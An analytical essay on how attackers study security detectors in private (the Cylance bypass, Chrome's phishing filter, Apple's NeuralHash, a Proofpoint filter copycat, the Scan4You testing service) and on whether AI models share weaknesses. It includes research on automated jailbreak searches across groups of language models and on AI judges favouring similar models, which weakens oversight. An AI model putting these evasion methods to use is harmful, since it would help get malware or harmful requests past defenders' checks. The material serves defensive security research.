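In March 2020, CERT/CC warned more broadly that a given input can be changed to fool a neural network, and wrote that it knew of no specific practical solution. This does not mean that every detector can be fooled on most malware by one simple change, or that two people could find that change in a week. Ashkenazy and Zini believed their approach would work on other products that relied mainly on AI, but they had tested only Cylance's. Ashkenazy named Deep Instinct and Endgame as possible examples and thought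 each would probably need a somewhat different method. Other researchers have since studied more detectors in private.

The evidence best fits a combination of two causes. Learned detectors in general can give too much weight to features an attacker can easily add, and Cylance's handling of false alarms seems to have made that weakness unusually large and easy to find.

### One bypass and one patch for many customers

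The case supports the first half of the monoculture argument. Ashkenazy and Zini studied one copy of the product, and what they learned applied to every customer with the same model and settings. Like the firewalls that Witty attacked, the product did not dominate its market. Vice ranked Cylance about eighth among companies that protect individual computers.

The low cost of the bypass makes the case for variety less clear. Suppose that a week's work by two skilled people costs $10,000, and that an attacker again earns an average of $49 per target. The attacker would need 205 targets to make a profit. If 10,000 targets were split evenly among ten detectors, each costing $10,000 to bypass, the attacker would still make a profit of $39,000 from each group of 1,000. Variety would deter this attacker only if the other detectors were much harder to bypass, and nobody knows whether they were.

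Central control helped with the repair. Cylance had a fix on its own servers three days after publication and could send new software to customers without waiting for each of them to act. The patch that would have stopped the Slammer worm, by contrast, depended on each administrator to install it.

The patch did not reach every copy at once. Cylance promised it to customers running current versions, and CERT/CC expected it to reach machines that had connected to the company's services since July 21. SE Labs' list of the versions it tested shows that Cylance had released at least four, with models built between May 2015 and April 2017. A customer who took the company's advertising literally and did not update for two years might have had none of the new protection. The bypass may not have worked on all of the older models, however, so some unpatched copies may not have been vulnerable.

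The home edition, Cylance Smart Antivirus, took longer to fix. On September 7, more than seven weeks after the first post, Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on it. Cylance had told the researchers that the business version was safe. They could not check this, but they still released the details they had withheld in July, including the text itself. This put home users at greater risk, because an attacker no longer had to repeat the week of analysis.

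Cylance was also able to respond quickly because the researchers announced what they had found. A criminal who discovered the same bypass would have kept quiet, and Cylance could not have started a repair until someone noticed that its product was missing malware. Its next routine retraining might have been up to six months away, and would not necessarily have removed the bias.

### Criminal use and the fate of the product

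There is no public evidence that criminals used this bypass. PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection*, which draws on a catalogue of attacks on AI kept by the US research organisation MITRE, classes the case as an exercise. CERT/CC mentions several families of criminal malware that got past the detector, but the researchers had altered those samples for their tests. The lack of evidence is fairly weak reassurance, because malware that a detector misses is hard to notice.

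Criminals tried something similar within months. Trend Micro's *Trickbot, Emotet Use Text About Trump to Evade Detection* (2020) describes malware that carried passages from news articles about Donald Trump's impeachment. By March 2020 the same malware families were using news about the coronavirus, according to SC Media's *Coronavirus news being used to sneak malware past AV programs*. Researchers believed that the text could fool products based on machine learning, but nobody knew how well it worked. Neither report connects the practice to Cylance, and SC Media notes that padding malware with news was not new, so the criminals may have had the idea long before Ashkenazy and Zini published theirs.

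Cylance's product stayed on the market after the bypass, and its owner, BlackBerry, continued to advertise how long its models lasted. BlackBerry (2023) claimed that one model gave 6 to 18 months of protection without an update. That is less than the 25-month average in the 2018 test, though the two figures may not come from comparable tests.

BlackBerry paid $1.4 billion for Cylance in 2019. In December 2024 it agreed to sell the business to the security company Arctic Wolf for $160 million in cash before adjustments, according to Data Centre Solutions' *Arctic Wolf to acquire Cylance*. BlackBerry also received shares in Arctic Wolf as part of the price. The announcements do not link the fall in value to the bypass, which was more than five years old by then. Arctic Wolf completed the purchase on February 3, 2025, and made Cylance's technology part of its Aurora Endpoint Security product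 line (Arctic Wolf, 2025).

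## How attackers obtain and study a detector in private

Ashkenazy and Zini worked for a week on their own copy of CylancePROTECT, and Cylance learned of the bypass only when the two published it. An attacker can study a detector in private by installing the product, building an imitation of it from its outputs, or paying a criminal service to run the tests.

### What privacy is worth

An attacker who tests harmful files on real targets risks alerting the defender with every blocked file, and leaves samples that the detector's maker can study. On a private copy, the attacker loses only time when a file is blocked, and a file that passes will also get past identical copies elsewhere.

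Suppose that each new variant of a harmful file has a chance p of evading the detector, and that each blocked variant has a chance d of making the defender notice and respond. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the attacker succeeds before anyone notices is

p / (p + (1 − p) × d).

| Chance that a defender notices a blocked attempt | Attacker's success if 1 variant in 50 evades | Attacker's success if 1 variant in 1,000 evades |
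|---|---|---|
| 0 (private copy) | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 50% |
| 1% | 67% | 9% |
| 5% | 29% | 2% |

Private copies take away much of the benefit of a better detector, because attackers can test against them without being noticed. Making the detector 20 times harder to evade only raises the average number of attempts such an attacker needs from 50 to 1,000. If the attacker had to test against the live detector and defenders noticed 1% of blocked attempts, the same improvement would cut the chance of evading it before being noticed from 67% to 9%.

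The maker's own testing is a poor substitute for this kind of search, because an attacker doesn't have to choose inputs at random. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a failure that occurs once in a billion inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of appearing in a million random tests.

### Chrome's phishing filter

In *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (2016), Liang, Su and colleagues studied a detector that Google includes in every installation of its Chrome browser to score web pages for signs of phishing. Chrome had over a billion users at the time, and the researchers thought the detector was probably the most widely used classifier in the world.

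The model had 2,130 scoring rules, built from 1,009 features. Google had scrambled the features to keep anyone who opened the model from reading them. The researchers still recovered 815 features with about a day of computing, which revealed 84.8% of the rules in full and another 9.2% in part.

They then altered 100 recent phishing pages, and all 100 got past the filter in the latest version of Chrome. One, a copy of a bank's login page, scored 0.9986 before the changes and 0.2784 after, against a threshold of 0.5. Because the test used real pages in the real browser, it is stronger evidence than a study that changes only lists of features.

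Chrome also checked addresses against lists of known phishing sites, so an altered page would stop working once it was on a list. When a page scored above the filter's threshold, Chrome sent a query to Google's servers, which could examine the page more thoroughly, before blocking it. Chrome did not report pages that scored below the threshold, so the servers could not catch them, however good their models were. Any product in which a local model decides what to send to the cloud has this weakness.

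Google later added a neural network that examines images of web pages, but anyone could still study the new detector in private. Miao, Feng and colleagues (2023), a team that included three researchers from the first study, tested it in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* and found that they could bypass it completely as well.

### Apple's NeuralHash

In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to detect known images of child sexual abuse among the photos people upload to iCloud. The first step would run on the user's device. A neural network called NeuralHash would convert each photo into a string of 96 bits, its hash, and the device would compare the hash with an encrypted list. Unlike the other detectors discussed here, NeuralHash only tests whether two images are versions of the same picture and doesn't judge what an unfamiliar image shows.

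Critics feared that a government might force Apple to search certain people's phones for other material. Apple (2021) answered that it could not secretly give some users a different version of its operating system, because all users worldwide would receive the same one and outside researchers could inspect it. This uniformity and openness were meant to protect users from misuse of the detector, but they also allowed attackers to study it.

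Outsiders began studying Apple's NeuralHash before the system was in use. On August 18, 2021, Schneier on Security's *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021) reported that someone had found NeuralHash in an existing version of the iPhone's software and reverse-engineered it. Someone else soon produced two different images with the same hash. According to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021), Apple replied that the version they had studied was not the one it intended to use.

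Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, took Apple's hashing network from a Mac and tested it on 10,000 ordinary photos. They changed the hash of every photo with alterations that people could hardly see. They also tried to give each photo the same hash as an unrelated picture from a stand-in list of 20,580 dog photos, and succeeded with 90.81% of the 10,000. Apple had found only three false matches when it compared 100 million ordinary photos with the real list, but it was measuring how often false matches occur by accident.

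In the first test, a photo counted as a success if even one of the 96 bits in its hash changed. That would be enough to avoid a match if the system required identical hashes, which was the understanding in *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*, a post on the blog Educated Guesswork. By altering the photos somewhat more, Struppek and colleagues could also change more than half of the hash bits for every photo. They concluded that such attacks will most likely always be possible when the model is on the user's device.

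A copy of NeuralHash gave an attacker only part of the system, however. The encryption prevented a device from determining whether a photo matched the list. Apple planned to act only when an account had about 30 matches. Its servers would then check the matching images with a second, independent hash, and employees would look at them before reporting anyone.

These safeguards protect innocent people from false accusations but don't prevent evasion, because an altered photo that doesn't match never reaches them. Educated Guesswork adds that people who wanted to avoid detection could stop uploading photos to iCloud. It also leaves open how much the second hash would help, since images that fooled NeuralHash would have to seldom fool the second hash too. The same condition applies to adding a second malware detector.

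Apple withdrew the plan after strong criticism but did not remove the network. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (2026), report that NeuralHash is still on all Apple devices, for a purpose Apple has not disclosed. They took a copy from an iPhone and looked for different, unaltered images with the same hash. Finding such a pair should take about 280 trillion calculations with an ideal 96-bit hash, but with pictures of faces they found several after about 65,000. Apple told them it had reproduced all their results. Once a detector is on people's devices, outsiders can keep finding new faults in it for years.

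### Imitating an email filter

An attacker who can't take apart a copy of a detector because it runs on its maker's servers can still use its outputs to build a substitute. The attacker collects a set of inputs and the detector's output for each, trains a new model to reproduce those outputs, and experiments on that model in private.

In 2019, researchers built a copy of Proofpoint Email Protection, a commercial email filter. The product wrote its scores into the headers of emails, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide. According to NIST's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), an entry in the US catalogue of software flaws, anyone who collected these scores could build a copycat model and learn from it how to write malicious emails that would score better. AVID (2023), a database of failures in AI systems, records that the researchers used what they learned from their copy to get emails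 past the live filter.

The public records don't give a success rate, so the case shows that the approach can work on a commercial product but not how well. *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at only 3.7 out of 10. Such ratings mostly reflect what an attacker can do to the flawed product itself, and an email that gets past a filter doesn't damage the filter. NIST classified the flaw as an "incorrect comparison", a category for code that compares two things wrongly, although the flaw's description mentions no such mistake. A catalogue designed for programming errors has no obvious category for a filter that worked as intended but revealed too much. The flaw still received a catalogue number, which the Cylance bypass did not.

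An imitation gives the attacker less certainty than a real copy, because it will classify some messages differently from the real filter. Collecting the scores also requires some contact with the real filter, which gives the maker a chance to notice. After that, the attacker can test any number of messages on the imitation without the maker's knowledge, and needs to send only the most promising ones.

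### Paying for tests

Criminals who want to know whether their malware will get past many antivirus products can pay someone to maintain copies of them all. The best-documented service that does this is Scan4You. The U.S. Department of Justice's 2018 press release *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service "Scan4you" Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison* summarises the evidence from the trial of Scan4You's operator, Ruslans Bondars, who lived in Riga.

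Scan4You charged hackers a fee to learn whether antivirus software would detect their malware. It operated from at least 2009 until 2016 and had at least thousands of users. *Judges convict crook of operating Scan4You Counter Antivirus Service* (Paganini, 2018) reports that it tested files against as many as 40 products. Legitimate scanning services tell their users that they share submitted files with antivirus companies. Scan4You promised not to share them. That promise was much of what its customers paid for, because an antivirus company could soon have written a signature for a shared file.

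One Scan4You customer tested malware that was later used to steal about 40 million card numbers from shops across the United States. The theft cost one retailer about $292 million. Another customer was developing the malware Citadel, which infected over 11 million computers and led to more than $500 million in fraud losses. The developer connected Scan4You directly to the Citadel toolkit, so users could test their files without visiting Scan4You's website.

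The court put the losses at $20.5 billion when it sentenced Bondars. That figure probably overstates the damage that testing caused, because some of the attacks would probably have succeeded without it. The case is much better evidence of demand for private testing. A jury convicted Bondars after hearing that criminals had paid for private tests for years, and they are unlikely to have kept paying if the tests had been useless.

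Demand for malware testing continued after Scan4You closed. On May 27, 2025, police in several countries seized AVCheck, which CyberScoop (2025) describes as a large-scale service for checking malware against antivirus tools. According to The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware*, they also took down three related websites that sold crypting, the use of software to make malware harder to detect. Crypting complements testing, which shows only whether a file passes.

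The U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* (2025) reports that investigators bought services from the sites undercover and confirmed that the services were designed for crime. Investigators also allege that email addresses and other data link the sites to known ransomware groups. These claims come from an affidavit supporting the seizure and, unlike the evidence against Bondars, have not been tested at trial.

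Testing services weaken the case for using a variety of detectors. If each criminal had to buy, install and update 40 products, few would test against them all. A service spreads that cost over thousands of customers. It shows a customer which products a file already evades, and so which targets are worth attacking, though it doesn't make any product easier to evade.

These services keep files away from antivirus companies, but the operator can see what customers do, and police can pose as customers or seize the server. An attacker who works alone on a spare computer avoids both risks.

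### Why a detector has no key

Detector makers often try to prevent private study by hiding how their products work. Cryptographers stopped relying on this kind of secrecy long ago. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that the enemy should be able to steal a military cipher system without causing trouble. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a system should stay safe when everything about it except its key is public. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces the idea from Kerckhoffs to the mathematician Claude Shannon, who wrote that "the enemy knows the system being used".

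With a good cipher, unlimited private experiments don't help the attacker. A 128-bit key, a common length, has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. A computer that tried a billion a second would need about 10^22 years to try them all. The attackers in the table above needed 50 or 1,000 attempts on average.

An ordinary detector has nothing that works like a key. Anyone who has a copy can find out what score it gives a file. The trained parameters come closest to being a key, but they make a poor one. Carlini and colleagues give two conditions for a secret that a defence may reasonably depend on:

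- The defender can easily replace it if it leaks.
- An attacker who queries the system cannot extract any information about it.

A detector's parameters are hard to replace and hard to keep secret. To replace them, the maker has to retrain the model, check it for new false alarms and send it to every customer. The Proofpoint case shows that a detector's outputs can reveal a good deal about its model, and when the detector runs on customers' machines, an attacker can study the model directly. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposes giving each classifier its own secret key, but ordinary products don't have one.

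Kerckhoffs's principle does not require makers to publish everything. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding the design of a well-built system can make it harder to attack, but they object to using secrecy as the main protection. In the cases described here, secrecy did not last long. Google's scrambling delayed the researchers by about a day, two people worked out Cylance's unpublished design in a week, and outsiders found NeuralHash before Apple put its system into use.

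An attacker who obtains a working copy of a detector can test it in private even if its design is secret. Microsoft has never published the algorithm behind PhotoDNA, an older tool for recognising known illegal images, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel write that its mathematical steps are still not public. But working code leaked, and they could use it to test as many images as they wanted.

Secrecy also has a drawback for honest users. Educated Guesswork notes that hiding NeuralHash would have made evasion harder but undercut Apple's promise that outsiders could verify what it did. Hall and colleagues argue more generally that publishing flaws pushes makers to fix them and teaches other designers what to avoid. That argument is weaker for detectors than for most software, because makers can rarely remove a detector's weakness completely, so the details of a bypass may remain useful to attackers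 long after publication. Liang and colleagues published their results on Chrome but left out sensitive details, which seems a sensible compromise.

When makers and buyers test a detector, they can at least assume that the attacker knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues describe resistance to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence as "an absolute bare-minimum" that is little guide to how the defence will withstand later attacks.

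### Running the detector on a server

Keeping the model on the maker's own servers is the most direct way to prevent private study. Detectors that run on users' computers may need this protection more than they used to. Chester (2026), in *Accelerating EDR Evasion with LLM-Driven Analysis*, reports that language models speed up the analysis of such security products, and mentions a similar report from another security firm, TrustedSec. Chester adds that local detection provides only a fraction of these products' benefit, because they also send data away for analysis.

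When a detector runs on its maker's server, the maker can record every query, limit how many a customer may send, and refuse customers who seem to be testing malware. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, notes that attackers can do some of their preparation offline. Its recommended defences, reproduced in PromptRiskDB, include limiting queries and making a model's outputs less informative, because both make the model harder to imitate accurately. The maker can also repair a detector faster on a server, since a corrected model protects every connected customer at once. Cylance, for example, repaired its own servers before its customers' machines.

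Records help only if someone notices the attacker in them. In the table, an attacker who needs 1,000 attempts on average succeeds half the time if defenders notice only one blocked attempt in 1,000. Attackers can make their queries harder to notice by spreading them over many accounts.

The server also has to return some answer. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 can carry up to 6.7 bits of information, while a plain "blocked" or "allowed" can carry at most one, so an attacker who sees only the verdict may need several times as many queries to learn as much. Withholding the score slows an imitation but doesn't prevent it. The simulated spammers in Lowd and Meek's study learned only whether each message got through, and they still found enough good words with a few thousand test messages.

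Customers still share one detector after it moves to a hosted service, so a bypass works against all of them until the maker fixes the detector. If the service fails, they all lose it at once.

A server can't protect machines without a connection, such as a traveler's laptop or factory equipment deliberately kept offline. Sending everything to a server would also be slow and reveal a great deal about users, such as every web page they visit. Many products therefore query the server only about files that a local model flags as suspicious, which gives them the same weakness as Chrome's filter.

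A maker could reduce this problem by having each machine also send the server a small random sample of the files that its local model considers harmless. If the machines send 1% of these files and an attacker uses the same file against 500 machines, the chance that at least one copy reaches the server is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. The server's model would still have to recognise the file as malware, but the attacker could not have practised on that model in private. Sampling would help much less against a spy who sends a file to a single machine, because the chance of the server receiving it would be only 1%.

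## Do different AI models share the same weaknesses?

An attacker who practises on a private copy of an AI model learns most about targets that run the same model. How much the practice helps against a different model depends on what the two have in common. People use the word "monoculture" for at least three situations:

- Organisations run identical copies of one model. If the settings are also the same, an input that fools one copy will nearly always fool the others.
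- Different models make the same ordinary mistakes when nobody is trying to fool them.
- Different models fail on the same deliberate attack, an input that someone searched for because it makes models fail.

Measurements of ordinary mistakes are only a rough guide to deliberate attacks. In the earlier example of two detectors with the same hard files, 3.25% of ordinary malware got past both detectors, compared with 30.25% of the files an attacker would choose.

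### Algorithmic monoculture

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) applies the idea of monoculture to decisions such as hiring. Suppose two employers choose from the same applicants, and each can either rely on its own judgement or use an algorithm that ranks applicants more accurately. If both use the algorithm and it overrates someone, the first employer hires that person and the second takes the next name on the same faulty list. If the second employer had used its own judgement, it would have assessed the applicants independently. The two employers can therefore make worse choices overall, even though each has good reason to use the algorithm.

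This argument doesn't involve an attacker, and the size of the harm depends on the market. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. It leaves the question open for other markets.

Individual applicants can still suffer if every employer rejects them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated this with real résumés and job descriptions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of its ranking. If all firms use the same model, they interview the same people, and 75% of applicants get no interview. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get none (0.75^20). When each of 20 firms used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none. Some of that agreement is probably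 justified, because any competent judge would reject a clearly unsuitable applicant. Researchers have to know the right answers to tell shared mistakes from shared good judgement.

### The same wrong answers

Kim and colleagues therefore also used multiple-choice questions, taking the answers from two public leaderboards that compare language models. For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

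| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, but on Helm accuracy had a much larger effect. According to the researchers' statistical model, coming from the same company added about 2 percentage points to a pair's agreement there, while predicted agreement rose from 60% to 74% when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Hugging Face, coming from the same company added about 7 points, sharing a basic design added about 8, and high accuracy in both models added 5. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

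The comparison with random answers makes the models look more alike than they are, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Two people who had never met would also tend to make the same plausible mistake. Any errors in the answer key would have a similar effect, because good models would agree on the right answer and the researchers would count their agreement as a shared mistake.

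This measure is also no use for detectors. A detector has only two possible answers, harmful and harmless, so two detectors that are both wrong about an input always agree. The relevant measure for detectors is how often both are wrong on the same input, compared with how often this would happen by chance.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an existing measure of this kind:

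similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. The two detectors with the same hard files were each right 90% of the time. By chance, they would both be right on 81% of harmful files and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. In fact they were both right on 83.25% and both wrong on 3.25%, so they agreed on 86.5%. Their similarity is (0.865 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. For questions with more than two options, Goel and colleagues count different wrong answers as a disagreement and also take into account how confident each model is in each option.

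They applied this measure to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers, so that similarities between models from the same developer would not inflate the result. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so question difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

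Similar mistakes are a problem when one model checks another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. A large Qwen model from Alibaba marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of a large Meta model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Meta model 51%.

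Both studies found that better models make more similar mistakes, but they are not independent evidence, because both used the Hugging Face leaderboard. They also relied mostly on multiple-choice questions and tested models that are now at least a year and a half old. Neither established why mistakes become more similar. Goel and colleagues found that the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and found some evidence that a different internal design may not be enough to make models' mistakes differ.

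### Counting the attacks needed to defeat a group

Researchers who study deliberate attacks usually report how often an attack succeeds against one model, or how often an attack made for one model also works on another. Neither figure shows how many different attacks someone would need to defeat most of a group. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose a measure of this:

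systemic adversarial robustness = fewest inputs that together defeat a chosen share of the models / number of models.

A model counts as defeated if at least one of the chosen inputs makes it give an unsafe or wrong output. A low value means that a few inputs are enough to defeat the whole group.

Suppose there are four models, A, B, C and D. The table shows four cases. Each set of brackets stands for one input available to the attacker and lists the models that input defeats.

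| Available inputs | Fewest to defeat three models | Fewest to defeat all four |
|---|---|---|
| (A, B, C, D) | 1 (robustness 0.25) | 1 (0.25) |
| (A, B), (C, D) | 2 (0.50) | 2 (0.50) |
| (A, B), (C), (D) | 2 (0.50) | 3 (0.75) |
| (A), (B), (C), (D) | 3 (0.75) | 4 (1.00) |

In every row, the attacker can defeat each model separately, so testing one model at a time would give the same result for all four cases. The best single input defeats two models in both the second and third rows, but the attacker needs two inputs to defeat all four models in the second row and three in the third. The earlier example of ten detector designs that each needed its own bypass corresponds to the last row, with a robustness of 1.

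The measure does not account for how much work each input takes to find. An attacker might prefer four easy attacks to one very difficult attack that works on every model. The lowest possible value also depends on the size of the group. It is 0.25 for four models and 0.125 for eight, so comparisons are safest between groups of the same size.

### Models with a shared teacher

Developers often train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, a practice called distillation. Student models from several companies can have the same teacher, and they may learn its weaknesses along with its skills.

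Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested this with two groups of language models, one of six (five Qwen models and one Llama model) and one of eight from five companies. They trained each model first on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reasons step by step, and then on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Opus. Before and after each stage, they ran an automated search for inputs that would make the models comply with 100 harmful requests, and used another AI model to judge compliance. The table gives the average number of inputs needed to defeat every model in the group.

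| Group | Original models | After training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | After further training on Claude Opus's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |
| Eight models | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |

Dividing by the size of the group gives the robustness. For the six models, it fell from 0.543 to 0.512 and then to 0.288, a drop of 47%. For the eight, it fell from 0.676 to 0.509 and then to 0.478, a drop of 29%. Most of the decline came from the second teacher in the group of six and from the first teacher in the group of eight, so the results do not show that either teacher is generally worse.

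An attacker needed about 1.2 inputs on average to defeat half of the six models at the start, and about 1.0 at the end. The original models were therefore already easy to defeat three at a time, and the shared teachers mainly made it easier to defeat the rest.

These experiments concern models that refuse harmful requests, not detectors that label files. The researchers also assumed an attacker with full access to every model in the group. This assumption is realistic for open-weight models, which anyone can download, but not for a model that runs only on its maker's servers.

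### What the search can miss

Nobody can try every possible input, so the researchers estimated the fewest inputs needed. They looked for one input that defeated as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeated the search on the others until they had defeated enough of them.

Suppose, as in the second row of the four-model table, that one input defeats A and B and another defeats C and D. A weak search might find the first input but miss the second, and then find separate inputs for C and D. The count would be three instead of two, making the models look more diverse than they are. A stronger search can lower the estimate toward the true number, but never below it. A high estimate may therefore mean that the models have different weaknesses, or only that the search missed the ones they share.

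Even if every search finds the best next input, the estimate can be too high. If there is also an input that defeats B and C, the method might choose it first and then need separate inputs for A and D, which again makes three. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues prove that if every step finds the best possible input, the estimate for defeating all eight models is at most 3.1 times the true number. If each step finds an input only half as good as the best one, the limit is 5.2 times. But nobody knows how close to the best a real search comes, so the proof can't be used to calculate how far off the published numbers are.

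Comparing the numbers from before and after training is more reliable than using either number alone, if the search works equally well both times. The researchers report the same trend with other search methods, so the decline is less likely to come from one method's quirks.

A harder problem is that the measure does not separate shared weaknesses from the weaknesses of individual models. If the search cannot defeat the chosen share of the group, the researchers record a robustness of 1, as if every model needed a separate input to defeat it. Suppose the aim is to defeat nine of ten models, but two resist every input. The robustness is then 1. If further training weakens one of those two, and three inputs can now defeat nine models, the robustness falls to 0.3, even though the other nine models are no more alike than before.

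Further training can also make a model comply with an unaltered harmful request, and the researchers count such a model as already defeated. Some of the decline in the table may therefore come from individual models becoming less safe.

The researchers partly addressed this by tracking both measures in a third group of ten small language models. As these models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the group's robustness fell by 15.0% and that of individual models by 5.3%, with the group measure starting to fall earlier. But the example of the ten models shows that a small change in one model can cause a large change in the group measure, so the difference between 15.0% and 5.3% is not conclusive.

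An experiment with much simpler models gives clearer evidence. The researchers trained 20 varied programs to recognise handwritten digits, then trained them further on about 240,000 images labelled by one teacher. Afterwards, far fewer inputs were needed to defeat 85% of the programs, though each program was not noticeably easier or harder to defeat separately. The shared teacher seems to have made their weaknesses more alike. Training each language model on a different teacher's outputs would help show whether the same is true of language models.

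### One flaw in 121

A test published in November 2026 seems to show that leading AI models are very different. The security company Echo had three models search for flaws in the same code, which came from three widely used open-source projects. The models were Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Echo's press release, which IT Business Net carried as *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026), gives the main results.

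The three models first reported 446 possible flaws. Echo removed duplicates, false positives, documented behaviour and flaws that an attacker could not reach, which left 121 distinct flaws, according to *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026). Of these, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two models and one by all three.

Echo concludes that a defender who relies on one model may never see a flaw that an attacker finds with another. Echo sells a product that runs several models, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion is reasonable. The models could still have the same abilities, because each may have found only a small and partly random selection of the flaws.

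Suppose the code contained 287 flaws and each of three searches found a random sixth of them. The chance that exactly one search finds a given flaw is 3 × 1/6 × (5/6)², or 34.7%. The chance is 6.9% for exactly two searches and 0.5% for all three.

| Searches that find the flaw | Expected number of flaws | Echo's result |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99.7 | 100 |
| Two | 19.9 | 20 |
| Three | 1.3 | 1 |

The match is close because 287 and one-sixth are the values that fit Echo's result, so the match is not evidence that the searches were random. But the calculation doesn't need three different models, since three searches by the same model would give the same figures if each found its own random sixth.

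Echo's test cannot rule this out. Smith (2026), who interviewed Echo researcher Yuval Saggie for *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped*, reports that each model ran only once per project. Echo therefore could not measure how much one model's results vary between runs.

Other tests suggest that a single search often finds only a small share of the flaws. In Vercel's *DeepsecBench*, which uses 231 known flaws, the best run found 30.7%, and 20 of 25 runs found less than 20%. Cloudflare, an Internet infrastructure company, found that one run caught about half the flaws that several runs caught together. The security company Aikido ran ten models three times each on 32 recently disclosed flaws. PentesterLab (2026), which trains security testers, reports that for most of the models, three runs combined found substantially more flaws than a single run.

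Some of the variation comes from where each model looks in the code. In Echo's test, only Claude Mythos found a flaw that let 512 bytes of bad input crash a program. Saggie told Smith that GLM-5.3 had never opened that part of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol had examined it but was looking for a different kind of attack. GLM-5.3's miss therefore doesn't show whether it would have recognised the flaw. In AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, all eight models tested detected another flaw when given the relevant code. A July newsletter from PentesterLab (2026) similarly reports that models found a flaw inconsistently, but almost all of them found it when they reached the right file.

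Some differences between models persist. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time. The models in Echo's test also disagreed about the severity of a flaw they had all examined. GLM-5.3 rated it critical, Mythos rated it high, and GPT-5.6 Sol dismissed it as documented behaviour. Echo rated it low after its own checks.

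False reports may also have made the overlap look smaller, if each model makes different ones. Echo tried to exploit the 55 flaws that the models had rated high or critical, and failed completely on 13. GLM-5.3 wrote the programs for these checks, so the results of all three models were checked with code written by one of them.

Echo's result is compatible with the finding that models share many mistakes. In the calculation with 287 flaws, the three searches find very few of the same flaws, but all three miss the same 166, or 58%. Adding two more searches still raises the share found from 17% to 42%, which helps the defender whether or not the searches use different models.

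The tasks also differ. On a multiple-choice test, every model answers every question, so the test compares their judgement on the same material. When searching a large body of code, each model chooses which files to read, so two models with identical judgement can return different lists of findings.

Echo could separate these explanations by running each model several times and checking whether two runs of one model overlap more than runs of different models. A fair comparison would also give each model the same budget. Mythos cost about $303 to run, GPT-5.6 Sol about $30 and GLM-5.3 about $22, so the money spent on the Mythos search would have paid for ten searches by GPT-5.6 Sol or 13 by GLM-5.3. If ten searches by GPT-5.6 Sol found most of the flaws that only Mythos had reported, the low overlap would mostly reflect how little each search covers. If all ten kept missing the same flaws,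 the two models would have different blind spots.

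## Mixing, randomising and hiding detectors

Defenders who cannot count on different products having different weaknesses can try to create those differences themselves. Software makers already do this for ordinary programs by automatically making random changes to copies, a technique called artificial diversity that Birman and Schneider recommended to the US Air Force. These changes stop many exploits but do almost nothing against evasion, so detector developers have had to look for other ways to make copies differ.

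### Random addresses in ordinary programs

Many exploits make a program jump to code already in the computer's memory, so the attacker has to know the address of that code. If every copy of the program loads the code at the same address, one exploit works on all of them. Address-space randomisation loads large parts of a program at random locations each time it starts. The program can still find its own parts and works as before, but an exploit with the wrong address jumps to a location that holds something else and crashes the program instead of taking control of it. The attack typically stops after two to four instructions, according to the workshop report by Birman and Schneider.

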